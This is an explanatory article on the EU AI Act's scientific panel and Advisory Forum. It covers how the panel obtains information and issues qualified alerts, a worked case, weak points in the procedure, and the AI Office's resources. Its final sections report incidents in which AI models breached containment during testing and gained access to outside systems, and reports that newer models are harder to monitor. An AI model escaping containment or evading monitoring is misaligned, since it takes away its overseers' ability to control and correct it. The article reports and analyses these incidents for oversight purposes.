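At its second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November, the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, to represent commercial ones. Both sides therefore have equal standing in the Forum's leadership, whatever their share of the seats. Lázaro Cabrera's organisation had also signed the April letter. Members also adopted rules of procedure, but the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* does not describe how the Forum will vote.

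The AI Office then presented subjects on which it may want advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Both subjects suit such a mixed group, since a consumer organisation may know how lonely users come to rely on a companion, and a software company knows which safeguards it can build into an agent. However, the AI Office had chosen the subjects, and the groups reported their conclusions to the meeting, which is less formal than issuing an opinion.

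The panel has moved faster than the Forum. By its meeting on 23 November, it had contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Forum may catch up once it receives formal requests, but Article 67 does not oblige the Commission to follow its opinions or explain why it rejected them. The Forum could use its annual report to compare its advice with the Commission's decisions, which would most directly answer ECNL's question about box-ticking.

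## How the scientific panel obtains information and issues a qualified alert

The scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a model whenever it sees reason to, while the Advisory Forum has to wait for the Board or the Commission to ask for its opinion. The panel needs evidence to make a convincing warning, and the company that built the model usually has the best evidence. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation therefore gives the panel a way to obtain company documents and a procedure for issuing alerts.

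### Evidence from outside the company

Panel members can start with public material, such as research papers and incident reports, or test a publicly available model themselves. They can also hold a hearing with stakeholders, where security researchers or a provider's customers, for example, could describe what they have seen. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions, but the Regulation does not specify whether the public may attend.

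The panel cannot compel anyone to attend a hearing or answer questions there. A hearing about one model would also reveal the panel's suspicions to the provider and its competitors, so hearings probably suit broad subjects better than suspicions about a single model.

### Asking the Commission to question a provider

If a company will not share documents voluntarily, the panel depends on the Commission's power to request information under Article 91. Only a rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a task, can ask the Commission to use this power for the panel, and at least a third of the members must authorise the request first. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs.

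The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to question the provider, so even a well-argued request does not guarantee an answer. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the Board on the requests and its decisions, so governments can see whether it repeatedly refuses the panel's requests.

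Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the provider sends, and only through secure means and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative need a rapporteur, but the Regulation gives them no way to appoint one. As the text stands, they cannot request information unless the Commission appoints one, however many colleagues support them.

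### What an alert must contain

Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" one of two things to issue a qualified alert. One is that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel has to point to a particular model and a particular danger, but the model does not have to be in the systemic-risk class.

The panel can also issue an alert when a general-purpose AI model meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Evidence of the model's capabilities or impact is enough, and the panel does not need to identify a specific danger. This ground is useful when a provider has not notified the Commission of a powerful model.

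The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, which can include information it gathered on its own initiative.

### From the vote to the AI Office's decision

A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 of the current 60. The Regulation's recitals justify this requirement by the consequences an alert may have for the provider. The panel can add more specific steps in its rules of procedure. Those rules must also cover voting by silence procedure, where members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel allowed this for alerts, it could issue an alert that few members had actively supported. The secretariat has to agree to the rules, and the AI Office jointly runs the secretariat, so the Office has a say in how the panel votes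 on alerts addressed to the Office.

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw it later. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93, which cover information requests, evaluations and requests for corrective action. If the AI Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it, and the Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

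If the AI Office decides to act, it must inform the Board before launching a measure. Otherwise it closes the alert.

### A worked case

Suppose a start-up releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities. A panel member tests it through its public interface and finds it as good as the leading models at breaking into computer systems. The Commission appoints her as rapporteur, with two contributors. She wants to see the company's own security tests, so she has to persuade 20 of the 60 members to authorise a request. She could probably justify asking for the test results, but not for the model's entire source code.

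The timetable below assumes that the Commission gives the company 30 days to reply and that the experts then need three weeks to prepare the alert.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rapporteur sends the AI Office her information request |
| 8 | The AI Office asks her for missing details |
| 15 | She supplies them, and the two-week period begins |
| 29 | The AI Office agrees, and the Commission sends the company its request |
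| 59 | The company replies, and the three experts get access |
| 80 | The panel votes for an alert and sends it |
| 90 | The AI Office asks the panel a question |
| 97 | The panel answers, and the two-week period begins |
| 111 | The AI Office has to decide by this day |

The vote on day 80 could easily fail. The panel needs 31 votes to issue the alert, so a vote of 30 to 15 would not be enough, even though two thirds of those voting supported it. At least 28 of the 31 supporters needed would not have seen the company's documents, because the access rules allow only the rapporteur and both contributors to see them. The rapporteur would have to convince the others without revealing confidential details.

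The panel could save almost two months by skipping the information request. An alert requires only reason to suspect, and her own tests might be enough for that. The AI Office could then use its powers to obtain the company's documents. The information request is most useful when the public evidence is too weak to persuade 31 members.

### After the AI Office decides to act

If the AI Office launches a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission appoint panel members directly to evaluate the model, whereas the Commission normally has to find other outside evaluators through an open call or procurement procedure.

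The Commission may request far more access for evaluators than an ordinary user has, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators test.

Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. This check is broader than the one for joining the panel. The provider can object in writing to an evaluator, and might well do so if the Commission chose the rapporteur who had written the alert. The rules do not expressly exclude a rapporteur who has finished that work, but the provider could argue that the rapporteur had already reached a conclusion.

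In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, so a serious danger is not enough by itself.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 52 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The provider then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. In the worked case, designation might matter more than any single measure, because these duties would continue after the investigation ended.

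Under the Implementing Regulation, the AI Office must close an alert if the Commission takes no measure under Articles 91 to 93, even if the Commission has designated the model. A closed alert therefore does not always mean that the Commission rejected the panel's concerns.

### Weak points in the alert procedure

The European Commission's *Recital 163* page says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but under the binding rules the AI Office must evaluate an alert and then decide whether to act. Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closes an alert. However, the Office must give reasons when it refuses an information request or a national authority's request for the panel's help.

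The omission makes it harder for the panel to respond. If the AI Office closed the alert in the worked case without explanation, the panel would not know whether its tests were flawed, the risk was too small or the Office lacked the staff to investigate. The panel could send a new alert, but it would have to guess what to change.

The Board might not hear about the decision either. The AI Office has to inform the Board before launching a measure, but the Implementing Regulation does not require it to do so when it closes an alert. The Board's task includes giving opinions on alerts, which implies that it should learn of them, though the Regulation does not say when.

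The Regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. This requirement does not mention alerts, although a reader could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion because alerts are among the panel's tasks under Article 68.

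The lack of pay for own-initiative work may also affect which models the panel investigates. The AI Office can support investigations that match its priorities, while members who suspect a problem with a model it has overlooked have to work for free.

Some of this caution is justified. A provider could lose customers if news of an alert got out before anyone had checked the panel's suspicion, and a detailed description of a dangerous capability could help people misuse it. The alert may also draw on trade secrets that the provider had to hand over. A provider facing a fine can inspect the case file, but the 2026 Regulation excludes the panel's internal documents and correspondence from that file. The provider must still receive any document mentioned in the preliminary findings against it, redacted where necessary.

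These considerations justify secrecy while the AI Office is examining an alert, but they don't justify withholding its reasons from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality. The AI Office could fix most of the problem with little effort by giving the panel a short written explanation and publishing the number of alerts it received and closed each year, without naming any company.

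### Who would follow up an alert

The AI Office also needs enough people to investigate. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

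The safety unit is small for the number of companies it oversees. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). If the unit had to read every reply, it would have little more than one person per company. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

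In November, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter asking for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary, the letter warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and called for more capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The panel can help with the technical side of such checks, but only officials can issue the requests and build a legal case. An overworked AI Office could also delay an alert by asking for more information, or close it without saying why.

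### The panel's first part in an investigation

MLex reported in 2025 that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations until the Commission's own powers took effect a year later. The panel could not issue alerts in that period, because the Commission appointed it only in June 2026 and Article 90 began to apply at the same time as those powers.

The panel's first opportunity to help came soon afterwards. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each reported that AI models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026). Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office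 found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed the loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a news story summarised by Uuk.

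The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, and its account does not mention a formal request by a rapporteur backed by a third of the members. The experts seem to have passed their questions to the AI Office, which included them in its own requests. This is much faster than the formal procedure, but it works only while the AI Office wants to ask the same questions. If the AI Office refuses a formal request, it must at least explain why.

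Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. EU officials say they already have the tools they need. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, according to Constantin.

The text partly supports both sides. Article 2(6), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company testing a future commercial product would struggle to meet that condition. The definition of a general-purpose AI model helps the companies more because it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. That argument would be much weaker for a model already on the market when the company tested it.

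The dispute also affects alerts because Article 90 covers only general-purpose AI models. If the definition excludes unreleased models, the panel could not issue an alert about a dangerous model until its provider had released it, even if the model had already caused damage outside the company during a test.

The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and invited members to suggest future topics, according to the European Commission. Members then began defining the panel's first projects, on model evaluation, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

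In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal probes that month.

The panel's rules of procedure do not appear to be public yet, although the Implementing Regulation requires their publication, so it is unclear whether members can pass an alert by staying silent. No qualified alert has been reported, but the AI Office could have received one and closed it without public notice.
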